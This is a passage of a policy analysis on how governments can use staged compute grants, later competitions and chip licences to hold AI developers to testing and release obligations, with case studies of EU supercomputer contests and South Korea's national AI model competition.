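Leverage can also end while the state still has compute to offer, if the developer's models earn enough to pay for chips elsewhere or the developer stops expecting another allocation. In the condition B ≤ d(c − b)V, V is zero when the state has nothing left to give, and it falls when the developer can afford its own chips. If the developer doubts that there will be another round, d is close to zero and V hardly matters. Getting more chips would help a ministry that has run out, but it would do little to influence a developer that doesn't need them or doesn't expect to receive them.

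### Working back from the last instalment

Suppose the ministry knows that the company will skip the tests on the model it trains with the last instalment. If even an untested model would be worth $35 million to the public, and the instalment costs $28 million to supply, the ministry gains $7 million by going ahead. The company then has 5 million hours to lose at the second gate, so the threat of losing them still deters a breach worth up to $14 million. The first gate works as before. Only the obligations that fall due after the last release are unprotected.

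Now suppose an untested model is worth only $15 million, because it might cause accidents. The ministry would lose $13 million by supplying the last instalment, so it refuses, however well the company has behaved. The company foresees this and has nothing to gain by passing the second gate, so it skips the tests on its second model too. The ministry foresees that and refuses the second instalment, and the same reasoning leads it to refuse the first. The programme never starts, although both sides would have gained from it if the company could have committed to running the tests.

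Even when the untested model is worth $35 million, the ministry would gain the same $7 million by supplying a company that had failed the second gate, so an official who was free to decide on the day would supply that company too. The gate works only if the ministry has committed both to release the compute after a pass and to refuse it after a failure. A contract can secure the release, because a company that has passed can sue for its compute, but a company that has failed has no reason to sue to enforce the refusal.

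Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, worked out when cooperation can survive a known end. The answer depends on the equilibria of a single round, which are combinations of choices that neither player would abandon on its own. If a round has only one equilibrium, the players can only repeat it, and cooperation unravels. If it has several, and each player does better in one than in another, the players can agree to finish on a good one after good behaviour and a bad one after a breach. With enough rounds, two players can then sustain almost any average result that gives each more than the other could hold them down to.

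A compute programme could have two such endings if its last instalment went to a joint project. Say the ministry and the company plan to run the model as a public service. To prepare, the ministry has to reserve machines and the company has to assign a team, at a cost of $2 million each. If both prepare, the company gains $28 million and the ministry $10 million. If only one prepares, it loses its $2 million. Each therefore wants to prepare if, and only if, the other does. This means they can agree that the project will go ahead only if the company has passed the second gate, so the company forgoes $28 million if it fails.

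The comparison works for projects in which each side needs the other until the end. It doesn't work for a plain grant of GPU-hours, because a company that already has the compute does better by skipping the tests whatever the ministry does, so it will skip them in the last round. The joint project is also weak because both sides would still gain by going ahead after a failed gate, and the company will certainly point this out.

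The ministry could try to hide when the grant ends by not announcing which instalment is the last. This is hard for a programme that has to publish its budget, and a company can usually work out when a fixed total will run out.

### When the model pays for the next one

Raymond Vernon described a related loss of bargaining power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. A government that wants a copper mine offers a foreign company generous terms, because the company can still invest elsewhere. Once the company has invested, it can't move the mine, and the government needs its help less. The government can then raise taxes or take over the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

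In a compute programme, the ministry is in the mining company's position, because it can't recover what it spent once the developer has the weights. But a model may be outdated within a year or two, and its owner will then want a new training run on newer chips, whereas a mine can produce for decades without much further investment. The ministry's government can also pass laws that apply to the developer, a power the mining company doesn't have in its host country.

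How much power the ministry loses depends on what the company could do without the ministry's compute. At $5.60 an hour, 1,200 chips cost about $4.9 million a month. Suppose the company cannot raise this money at first, so losing the next allocation would mean losing a model from which it expects $150 million. If its first model starts making a profit of $5 million a month, the company can pay for the chips itself, and a refusal costs it only the $50 million that free compute would have saved. If the model also attracts an investor who supplies cheap chips, that saving might fall to $10 million, as in the earlier example of a better outside option.

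| Company's position | Cost of losing the next allocation ($ million) | Largest gain from breach deterred ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot pay for other chips | 150 | 67.5 |
| Can rent at the market price | 50 | 22.5 |
| Has an investor with cheap chips | 10 | 4.5 |

These figures use the same discounting and renewal gap as the basic example. The company's first success removes two-thirds of the threat. The rest remains because a company that can afford to rent chips would still rather get them free.

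*Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) reaches a harsher conclusion about countries that borrow abroad. It proves that if lenders can punish default only by refusing further loans, a country will at some point do better by defaulting, provided it can still save and buy insurance abroad afterwards. Suppose a country owes $100 million today and, if it repays, can borrow $60 million next year. If it instead defaults and invests the $100 million at 5 per cent, it will have $105 million next year. It can then spend the $60 million it would have borrowed and still have $45 million and no debt. The paper concludes that lenders need a direct penalty, such as legal action or interference with the country's trade.

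A developer can't save GPU-hours, but it can save money and pay a cloud company in advance. If the invented company skips its tests and gains $30 million, it can buy about 5.4 million GPU-hours, roughly half of the 10.5 million in the ministry's next allocation. It would need to gain about $59 million to replace the whole allocation.

Lenders expect to get back at least what they lend, so a country that stops repaying keeps enough to replace the later loans. The ministry, however, gives the company compute worth $59 million and asks for tests and reports that cost $9 million. Its threat of refusal still has force because the programme is a subsidy. If it charged nearly the full market price for the compute, or attached conditions that cost the company nearly as much, it would be in much the same position as the lenders in Bulow and Rogoff's argument.

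The argument also assumes that somebody will accept the defaulter's money. Cloud companies normally will, unless a law forbids it. But in a shortage, $30 million may not buy connected chips for several months, which gives the ministry some leverage that a lender in a well-supplied capital market wouldn't have.

### Europe's 2024 challenge

The European Union has held two contests for large AI models with supercomputer time as the prize. In the Large AI Grand Challenge, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours: Lingua Custodia in France, Textgain in Belgium, Tilde in Latvia and Unbabel in Portugal. EuroHPC then gave another 800,000 hours to Multiverse Computing in Spain, which had come fifth. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, the five had twelve months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters (weights), and would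 then "have to" release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. In the announcement from LUMI, one of the supercomputers that supplied the time, the four main winners were only "expected" to do so.

Tilde complied, publishing a 30-billion-parameter model called TildeOpen in 2025. The two announcements can't show whether the other four complied, because both date from the time of the award. Neither mentions a penalty or any hours held back until a winner published.

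The obligation fell due when the winner had used up its prize, so the organisers' only remaining leverage was the prospect of later compute. An equal share of the 8 million hours would be 2 million, worth $11.2 million at $5.60 an hour, although that rate is probably too high for those machines, which have older chips. The contest attracted 94 proposals and five won, so an ordinary applicant's chance was about 5 per cent. The second contest opened more than two years after the first. Even if the organisers were certain to exclude a winner that broke its promise, the hope of winning again would deter only breaches worth up to about $0.5 million to the winner.

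That may have been enough, because the obligation was light. A winner could publish a paper and keep its weights, so it had little to gain by publishing nothing. If the contest had required all five to publish weights that they could otherwise have sold for $30 million, the risk of losing a 5 per cent chance of another prize would not have deterred them from withholding the weights. EuroHPC could also have excluded a winner from its ordinary access calls, which these firms might want to use several times. It threatened to exclude users who didn't submit their final reports.

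The next contest gave the winners even less to look forward to, because it had a single prize and required applicants to show that they had developed models with more than 100 billion parameters. A winner that had built only the 30-billion-parameter model required by the first contest could not have qualified.

### Europe's 2026 challenge

In that second contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, one project receives up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The model must have at least 400 billion parameters. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) is the fullest public summary of the rules. A company had to lead the bid, and the industrial participants had to be established in the EU and under EU control. They also needed expertise in all the official EU languages. The model must comply with the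 EU AI Act, and the winner must publish its weights and architecture.

In June 2026, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the contest winner (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The published summaries mention no gates, no reserve and no penalty for keeping the weights private. The contest's guide for applicants or the consortium's own agreement may be stricter.

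Since EuroHPC supplies the computing over a year, it can at least cut off the consortium during training. None of the announcements gives the award in GPU-hours. If EuroHPC had 48,000 suitable GPUs, about twice as many as its JUPITER machine has, 2.5 per cent of them would be 1,200 GPUs, the same number as in the hypothetical ministry's programme. Over a year they would provide 10.5 million GPU-hours.

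EuroHPC's leverage then depends on when the consortium has to publish. If a first version is due after six months, EuroHPC still has 5.25 million hours to withhold, worth about $29 million. With a renewal gap of 0.5, that can deter a breach worth nearly $15 million. If the only release is due after the year ends, EuroHPC has nothing left to withhold from this award. Adding a six-month release to the agreement would require no extra compute, though an early version of a model this large might not be worth publishing.

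Open weights affect both sides' positions in later bargaining. EUROPA will find it harder to earn enough to pay for its next model, because anyone can offer the same model to customers, so it may depend on public compute for longer. EuroHPC can also more easily refuse EUROPA a second award, since another European team could start from the published weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can argue that the government's investment will be wasted if someone else gets the next allocation.

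### South Korea's frontier project

The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* reports that South Korea's government has set aside 4.7 trillion won to invest in a frontier AI model. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and 800 billion would buy training data. Participating companies have to add private money. The GPUs would provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, more than eight times the invented company's 10-million-hour grant, and each hour would deliver more computation because the chips are newer.

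The ministry originally considered giving the job to the two eventual winners of its existing competition for national AI models. It changed its mind because that competition supplied each team with only about 1,000 GPUs, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, thought a sudden jump to more than 10,000 would look like favouritism. He told parliament that the ministry had first planned a grant but then chose an open call and an equity investment (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*).

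Officials have a serious argument for concentrating the chips. 조 (2026) explains in *국가대표 AI 경쟁 판 바뀐다… ‘프런티어 AI’ 프로젝트로 전환 검토* that the existing competition's successive evaluations took time and that its GPUs were spread over several companies at the start. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said companies and experts agreed that Korea could keep up only by concentrating its resources. Concentrating the chips can conflict with allocating them in stages, but it doesn't have to. The government could choose one developer, give it all 10,000 chips to use, and still review its conduct every six months.

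Whether one large grant ends the leverage depends on who owns the chips. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, with total AI spending of 9.4 trillion won, the amount the government had proposed (김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The ministry planned to open the call for applications after that vote, choose a lead developer as early as February and start in March 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. But the budget doesn't set the terms. In October, the ministry had no specific plan for distributing the GPUs (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*), and it had not decided whether to set up a special company for the project.

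If the state transfers the chips to such a company as its share of the capital, it gives away years of computing on the first day. It could spend the same budget all at once but keep the chips and let the developer use them, which would let it withhold computing time in the second and later years.

The shares the state would get for its money might replace some of the leverage it loses. A large shareholder can vote on directors and demand information, and it keeps these rights after the GPU-hours run out. The state's influence would depend on the size of its stake. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, described a company with about 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money, which would give the state 31 per cent. Equal contributions would give it half. Bae said that he had not decided on the public share. According to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게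 추진"* (안, 2026), the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment. However, a bank's financial review is unlikely to cover whether the company has tested its models for safety.

Owning shares also gives the state a reason to tolerate breaches. If the developer makes $30 million by releasing a model before testing it, a state that owns 31 per cent of the developer gains about $9 million from the breach. If the ministry that ought to object did so, it would have to explain to parliament why it had reduced the value of a public investment.

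Private partners may not accept much state control either. The South Korean government planned to own 51 per cent of its national AI computing centre while private partners ran the business, according to ZDNet Korea's *美 스타게이트·中 딥시크 추격한다"…韓, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅 센터 2027년 개소*. No one bid in either of two rounds in 2025, and the government gave up the majority stake.

### A credible next competition

A government that has used up one grant can announce another, which gives developers that want it a reason to keep their old promises. This works only if the new competition takes past conduct into account and offers enough compute to matter. A Korean grant was too small to meet the second condition. In September 2026, a consortium led by Naver Cloud won up to 256 GPUs for ten months to build a cybersecurity model, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*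 (2026) reports. The consortium planned to add 4,000 GPUs from Naver Cloud and 256 from LG, so the state was supplying less than 6 per cent of the chips, and withdrawing them would only have inconvenienced the consortium.

A larger allocation helps less than it seems if many developers compete for it. Suppose the next allocation is worth $50 million to the invented company, which has a 20 per cent chance of winning it if it has kept its promises and no chance if it hasn't. The chance of winning then deters breaches worth up to $9 million. If the ministry raised that chance to 50 per cent by giving priority to developers with a clean record, it would deter breaches worth up to $22.5 million.

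The objection to giving past recipients priority is that it shuts out better newcomers. Korean officials face this problem with the two finalists of the existing competition. Ryu said that the ministry was considering an incentive for the finalists, in order to respect their expectations and maintain trust in its policy, but that this must not distort the allocation of resources (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). A ministry could limit this harm by using a clean record only to decide between proposals of similar quality, but the renewal gap would then be small.

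Developers also have to believe that the next competition will take place. The Korean government plans to pay for the frontier project from a new Future Fund. Under the December budget deal, it can change the fund's spending by no more than 20 per cent without parliament's approval, down from 30 per cent in the original proposal (The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026)). The lower limit gives developers some protection against sudden cuts, but makes it harder for officials to promise a big second round on their own authority.

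### Support for running the model

A state can pay for training once and then supply the compute for serving users month by month. This preserves more leverage when the model is very large. The invented company's first model took up 60 gigabytes and needed only a few chips. Bae expects a frontier model to have 2 trillion to about 10 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 4 to 20 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would need 50 to 250 of them just to hold the weights, and a popular service would need many copies. A Korean developer without its own data centre would therefore depend on the state's GPUs long after training ended.

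However, a service with many paying customers can soon cover its own computing costs, so the state's support matters most for models that few people pay for. Open weights further weaken the state's leverage. EUROPA's model would take up at least 800 gigabytes, or about ten H100 chips per copy, and any cloud company could offer it to the public. If EuroHPC refused to run the model because the consortium had stopped reporting incidents, users could switch to another host, and the consortium might lose very little.

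### Chips that need a renewable licence

Sastry and colleagues discuss a chip licence. In one possible design, the manufacturer stores the regulator's public key (a number that anyone can use to check the regulator's digital signature) in each chip. The regulator then uses its secret key to sign a short message containing the chip's serial number and a number of hours. The chip checks the signature, counts down the hours as it works, and slows down or stops when they reach zero. A developer that breaches its obligations doesn't get the next message.

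The longer the licence, the more computing a developer can do after a breach. A monthly licence for 10,000 chips allows 7.3 million GPU-hours at a time, nearly three-quarters of the hypothetical company's 10-million-hour grant, while a weekly licence allows 1.7 million. Shorter licences give the regulator a stronger threat, but a technical fault at the regulator could then stop every licensed chip within days, including those serving hospitals.

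Chips already in use don't have this feature, and a developer could copy its weights to them. The counter would also have to resist tampering by an owner who has the chip in its own building and plenty of time. Anyone who stole the secret key could issue unlimited licences. A country like South Korea would have to persuade Nvidia, an American company, to build the device, and Washington might insist on holding the key, in which case Korea would have paid for 10,000 chips that another government could switch off. If the Korean state kept the chips in its own data centre, it could cut off a developer by closing the developer's account, and wouldn't need licences.

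## What happened when South Korea tied later GPU access to staged reviews?

South Korea's first competition for national AI models comes close to the arrangement in which the state keeps the chips and decides who may use them. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched it in June 2025 as the Independent AI Foundation Model Project (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies can build on). The ministry rents GPUs, lets teams use them for several months, reviews the models they build, and supplies GPUs for the next stage only to teams that pass. By December 2026 it had held two of the three planned reviews and cut three teams.

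### Five teams, two of them also suppliers

On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, The Asia Business Daily reported. The mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, LG AI Research, NC AI and Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver, led the teams. The ministry turned down Kakao, KT and the start-up Motif Technologies, among others. It planned to drop one team every six months until two were left, and to support those two until the end of 2027. The target was 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best recent models.

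Each team got 2.8 billion won (about $2 million) to prepare training data, and access to data that the ministry was buying for all of them. The GPU support for 2025 was 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s, but only LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage received any. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had won the contracts to rent GPUs to the ministry for the project. If they had also received GPU support, the ministry might have paid them to use their own chips. They would become eligible in the second half of 2026, after their rental contracts ended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*.

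According to ZDNet Korea's *"주사위는 던져졌다"…국대 AI 첫 탈락자, 1차 발표회서 판가름?*, SK Telecom supplied 1,024 B200s to Upstage and LG AI Research, and Naver Cloud supplied 1,024 H200s to its competitor NC AI. The chips reached the teams at different times. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that Upstage had trained its model on 504 B200s in a little over two months. That is about 700,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the hypothetical ministry's first grant.

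By the first review, the state had given two of the five teams data but no compute. Naver Cloud would have had to pass two reviews before receiving any GPUs. In one respect this put the state in a strong position, because it had not yet handed over anything it might regret. But a company that can rent more than a thousand GPUs to the government is unlikely to need the government's GPUs very badly.

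Each team could earn up to 100 points: 40 for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user assessment. Ten outside experts examined the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 AI professionals, including start-up founders, tried services built with the models. The ministry and the teams settled the criteria only in mid-December, about two weeks before the teams presented their models, so they had done much of their training without knowing exactly how the ministry would score the models.

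A separate rule could exclude a team regardless of its points. Each team had to train its model "from scratch", starting with fresh weights rather than weights someone else had trained.

### Why Naver Cloud lost its place

On 15 January 2026 the ministry cut two teams instead of one. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud broke the originality rule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Its model could process video and sound as well as text, and it used open-source video and audio encoders without changing their weights. Encoders turn pictures or sound into numbers a language model can work with.

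The licences allowed this, and the ministry did not object to open-source tools as such. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said a team using an existing open model should have cleared its weights completely and retrained it on data the team obtained itself. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part played only a minor role. The ministry's experts disagreed about how important that part was. Ryu also said Naver's explanation came too late to count because the evaluation had already started, and that, as far as he knew, the company had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders.

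This breach was easy to find because Naver Cloud had named the encoders in its technical report. If it had not, the experts' access to training logs would have helped. That access also matters for later rounds, because companies would have a reason to disclose less if the ministry punished them for what they disclosed and had no other way to check.

A review of the design in autumn 2025 would have been better still. The choice of encoders was visible before the main training run, when Naver Cloud could have changed it and the ministry could have explained what it would accept. By January the company had finished a model on its own chips, and the ministry could withhold only support it had not yet provided.

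That support was worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) to each team that received it, based on the ministry's August 2026 estimate of the cost of renting 1,000 B200s for six months. Three of the original five teams would remain after the first two reviews, so an average team that kept every rule could expect about $18 million from it before discounting. Naver Cloud hardly needed the support, since it later committed 4,000 GPUs to the cybersecurity model, four times as many as the state would have lent it.

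A larger prize might not have changed Naver Cloud's behaviour, because the company seems to have thought that its encoders were acceptable, or at least too small a part of the model to matter. The ministry replied that its guidelines contained the relevant wording and examples and that it had explained the rule at information sessions. But it also promised to consult academics and companies and write more detailed guidelines on training from scratch, possibly with "differentiated scoring".

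Differentiated scoring would be fairer to a team that borrowed one small component, but it could also weaken the rule. If a team lost three points for reusing an encoder but saved enough compute to gain five on the benchmarks, it would come out two points ahead. Only exclusion or a deduction larger than the likely benefit would prevent this.

Both teams had ten days to object. Naver said it accepted the decision and would not try to rejoin, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry had shown it would drop one of the country's best-known technology companies, even though this left it with one team fewer than it wanted.

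### The extra round

To fill the gap, the ministry opened a further round for one more team. Any qualified company could apply, including the original applicants and the companies the ministry had just cut. The ministry let the three remaining teams start their second stage immediately. Ryu explained that the rented GPUs would otherwise have sat idle during the wait, and promised the additional team the same total time, GPUs and data.

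Naver Cloud could have trained new encoders and re-entered, but it declined. NC AI also declined, preferring to concentrate on AI for particular industries and for physical machines. Kakao declined too, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender* (2026) reported that KT was also staying out when the round opened on 23 January.

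Industry sources told Korea JoongAng Daily that the extra round had come abruptly and that many companies saw little return for the risk. A manager at a start-up complained about the burden of running a large consortium, and said that Naver's removal had made the project look like "a contest of mutual accusations". Teams competing for a shrinking number of places have a reason to look for each other's breaches, which helps the ministry find them. But this scrutiny also makes companies less likely to join, and the ministry can't threaten to withhold later allocations from a company that stays out.

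Reputation probably mattered as much as GPUs. An industry official later told The Korea Times that people had worried from the start that losing companies would appear to lack technical ability. That damage to reputation adds to the penalty for breaking a rule, but a company that follows every rule and comes last faces it too. Naver had already suffered one public defeat and would have risked another.

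The companies that declined still had access to some state support. The government chose Naver Cloud's consortium for the cybersecurity model eight months after removing the company from the national competition. Kakao and KT each lead a consortium for "AI for Everyone", a public AI service due to open on 15 December 2026, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which draws on the Korean outlet The Elec. A developer that can move from one public programme to another has less to fear from losing its place in any of them, though there may be good reasons to keep the programmes separate, since an unsuitable encoder does not make a company unfit to work on cybersecurity.

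Motif wanted the place. The ministry had rejected Motif in August 2025, and it joined in February 2026, so it had less time to prepare than the other three teams.

### Motif keeps the rule and still loses

The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that Motif trained a 314-billion-parameter model from scratch. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The other three Korean models scored between 31 and 37, but on 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated.

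The ministry at first withheld the teams' scores. It published them on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the results. The ministry had changed how it allocated the 40 benchmark points since January. The outside index now accounted for 25, and tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, accounted for the other 15.

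| Team | Outside index (25) | NIA tests (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Without the user assessment, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage. Most of the 25 user points came from the 49 AI professionals and the rest from a new panel of 185 members of the public. Ryu said the public panel had not decided the outcome, and the figures support this, since Motif would still have finished last if only the public scores had been left out.

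*공정성 논란 휩싸인 독파모… 과기정통부, 모티프 이의제기에 세부점수 공개* (곽, 2026) reports that Motif also objected to how the ministry converted the index into points. The ministry seems to have roughly divided each index score by four, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage became 2.5 points out of 100. If it had given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished third with about 79 points, and LG AI Research would have dropped out with just under 78. Scaling the scores against the world's best model at the time, which had 63 index points, would still have left Motif last. The choice of conversion method could therefore determine which company received $30 million of compute.

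Motif also asked whether users had known whose model they were trying, since brand recognition may put a start-up at a disadvantage against LG or SK Telecom. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and that none had objected to the final version. It promised to decide on Motif's objection within 15 days, according to 세계일보's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… “평가 기준 공개하라”*. By 11 September it had dismissed the objection and said it would explain the reasons later, according to a headline listed with an article by 이.

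On the day the ministry published the scores, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also questioned whether an evaluation method designed a year and a half earlier still suited a technology that changes every three to six months.

Like Naver Cloud, Motif lost its place and received no GPUs from the next stage, even though nobody accused Motif of breaking the originality rule. In a contest that drops one of four teams, the renewal gap for an average team cannot exceed 75 per cent, and the limit falls to 67 per cent when two of three teams advance. Following a rule can even make a team more likely to lose, if the compute it spends on training its own components would have raised its benchmark score.

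The ministry could reduce this problem by rewarding compliance separately from performance. For example, it might have let Motif use 250 GPUs for the following six months, at a cost of about 10 billion won, because the company had kept its obligations. Motif would then still have had something to lose. 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, quotes two academics who wanted a way for losing teams to continue their work, although their concern was the health of the Korean industry, not enforcement. One of them, Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University, said those teams' next six months would show whether the project was really about building an ecosystem.

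Motif has found at least one other route to customers. *KT Processes 500 Billion AI Tokens on OpenRouter* (Kim, 2026) reports that KT, which also lost in 2025, now runs Motif's model on Korean infrastructure and sells access through OpenRouter, an international marketplace for AI models. KT gives usage figures only for its seven models combined, so Motif's share could be large or tiny.

### What a team had to do to pass

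The two reviews tested originality and performance. Safety played a small part in the scoring. *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어* (송) lists it as one of seven subjects in the NIA's August tests, along with mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and instruction-following. If the NIA weighted the subjects equally, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100. The experts also praised LG AI Research for managing its model's risks.

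A team could make up for a poor safety score with a slightly better interface. The published criteria did not require teams to test models for dangerous abilities before release or to report incidents afterwards, so the project offers no direct evidence that the threat of losing GPUs makes developers do either. The originality rule was also easier to enforce than many safety duties would be. The experts could compare Naver Cloud's model with its technical report and with public encoders, whereas an incident may happen months after a review, where the ministry cannot see it.

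The ministry did not make its performance target a condition for more GPUs either. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) calculates that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 points on the outside index in August to reach 95 per cent of the world's best. Motif got about three-quarters of the leading model's score and LG AI Research about half, yet the ministry gave LG AI Research and the other two survivors more GPUs than before. Because it ranked the teams against each other, someone would win each instalment however far they all fell short. With a fixed threshold, each team would have known exactly what it had to achieve, but the ministry would have had to stop the project in August, at least if it had used this index.

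### More GPUs and a less certain future

The ministry promised each of the three surviving teams 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first half. Some English-language reports can be read as saying the three teams share 1,000, but 유 (2026), in *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’*, puts the cost at 40 billion won per team and 120 billion won for all three, which fits 1,000 per team. Over six months, 1,000 chips provide about 4.4 million GPU-hours.

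At the same briefing, however, Ryu said the ministry was reviewing whether to continue supporting the two finalists in the same form in 2027, The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. Officials were already planning the separate frontier project. By late September, there were reports that the ministry might not hold the third review. Bae wrote on Facebook that the review would go ahead as planned, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

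On 2 October Ryu held a briefing to clear up the confusion, but the briefing added to it. He said the ministry would choose two finalists, but 안 also quotes him as saying it was still considering whether to support them as originally planned. Reporters kept asking how the two projects were related. That night the ministry said in a further statement that it would hold the third review in February 2027 and provide the fourth and last stage of support. It was still considering changes to the scale and form of that support, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

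When critics said the companies no longer knew what to expect, Ryu pointed to the application guidelines, which allow the ministry to adjust or suspend support depending on the government's budget, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. He denied that the ministry was using this wording to escape responsibility, and said a government has to be able to justify a change of policy. The clause itself is unremarkable, since few governments could promise compute for 2027 before parliament had approved the money.

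The risk of budget cuts weakens the incentive to comply, because a cut would take GPUs from honest and dishonest teams alike. Suppose each finalist receives 1,000 GPUs from March to December 2027, which would cost about 67 billion won, or $50 million, at the ministry's August price. An average team that complies has a two-in-three chance of getting them. Even if the ministry were certain to catch and exclude a team that broke a rule, this would deter only breaches worth up to $33 million to the team. If teams thought there was a one-in-four chance that the ministry would withdraw the GPU support, that figure would fall to $25 million. They have some reason for doubt, because the ministry told Korea JoongAng Daily that it had not set aside a separate GPU budget for the project this year, and it mentioned only personnel costs when describing the proposal for next year.

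### Preparing for February 2027

The third stage began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January, and the ministry expects to finish the review in mid-February. It had originally planned to choose its two finalists by the end of 2026. In October officials were still discussing the criteria with the teams, so the teams would again use part of their compute before the criteria were final. Ryu defended this by calling the project a game with a "moving target", in which the ministry adjusts its goals as AI advances.

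Revising the performance benchmarks makes sense, because one that distinguished good models from bad ones in 2025 may be useless by 2027. But an originality rule or a duty to test for safety doesn't need to change every six months, and a team can plan around it only if it stays the same. The ministry could have settled those rules in 2025 and continued to revise the benchmarks.

To make misunderstandings less likely, the ministry will ask each company to sign a statement confirming that it understands the criteria once they are settled. If the criteria are precise enough about borrowed components, this would make it harder for a team to claim, as Naver Cloud did, that one was too minor to matter. Experts have made suggestions that would also help. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted the ministry to judge usability by figures that others can reproduce, such as response time and the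 cost of serving the model. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean technology company, proposed recording exactly which version of a model the reviewers tested, so that someone could check the result later.

LG AI Research came last on benchmarks in August and has been working to improve its performance on them. In November it released an interim model, K-EXAONE 2.5, free of charge. The company says that eight weeks of further training improved performance across 24 benchmarks by more than 70 per cent, and that it will use the same techniques in the model it enters for the third review (The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026)). Its score on a test of automating office tasks rose from 16.9 to 74.6, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. Both results are LG's own measurements. The interim model supports only two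 languages, down from ten in its predecessor, and LG published no scores for Korean.

이 thinks the August result influenced LG's emphasis on benchmark figures. If so, the prospect of another review quickly affected how a large company used its compute, although LG also has commercial reasons to want a better model. The effort went into what the reviewers measure, so a ministry that wanted the same effort to go into safety tests would have to make them count for more than 2 points or make passing them a condition for the next GPUs.

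After February the ministry will have fewer ways to apply pressure. The project has three reviews, and the last one comes before the finalists receive their final stage of support. If the ministry releases the GPUs month by month, it can still cut off a finalist during 2027, but it has announced no further review to decide this. A finalist's main reason to meet its remaining obligations may then be the much larger frontier project. By November, 이 reported, the ministry planned to offer the finalists the first chance to take part in that project. But the ministry may choose the frontier developer as early as February, so a finalist could learn whether it had been chosen before it had used most of its GPUs from the smaller project.

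## Do recipients comply when their next instalment is at risk?

South Korea has cut three teams in two reviews, too few cases to show whether the threat of losing GPUs makes developers keep their promises. Funders and buyers in other fields have made similar threats to many more recipients and counted how many complied. Medical research funders are in the position most like the hypothetical ministry's, because scientists usually publish a paper after they have spent the grant that funded it.

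### The US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires scientists to submit papers from research it has funded to PubMed Central, a free online archive. Its 2008 policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months after publication before the public could read them. A newer policy, in force since July 2025, ended that delay, according to NC State University Libraries' *National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*. NIH pays its grants in yearly instalments. NC State University's *NIH Public Access Policy* explains that a scientist with a three-year grant gets the first year's money at the start and submits a progress report two months before the second year begins. If the report is satisfactory, NIH releases the next year's money.

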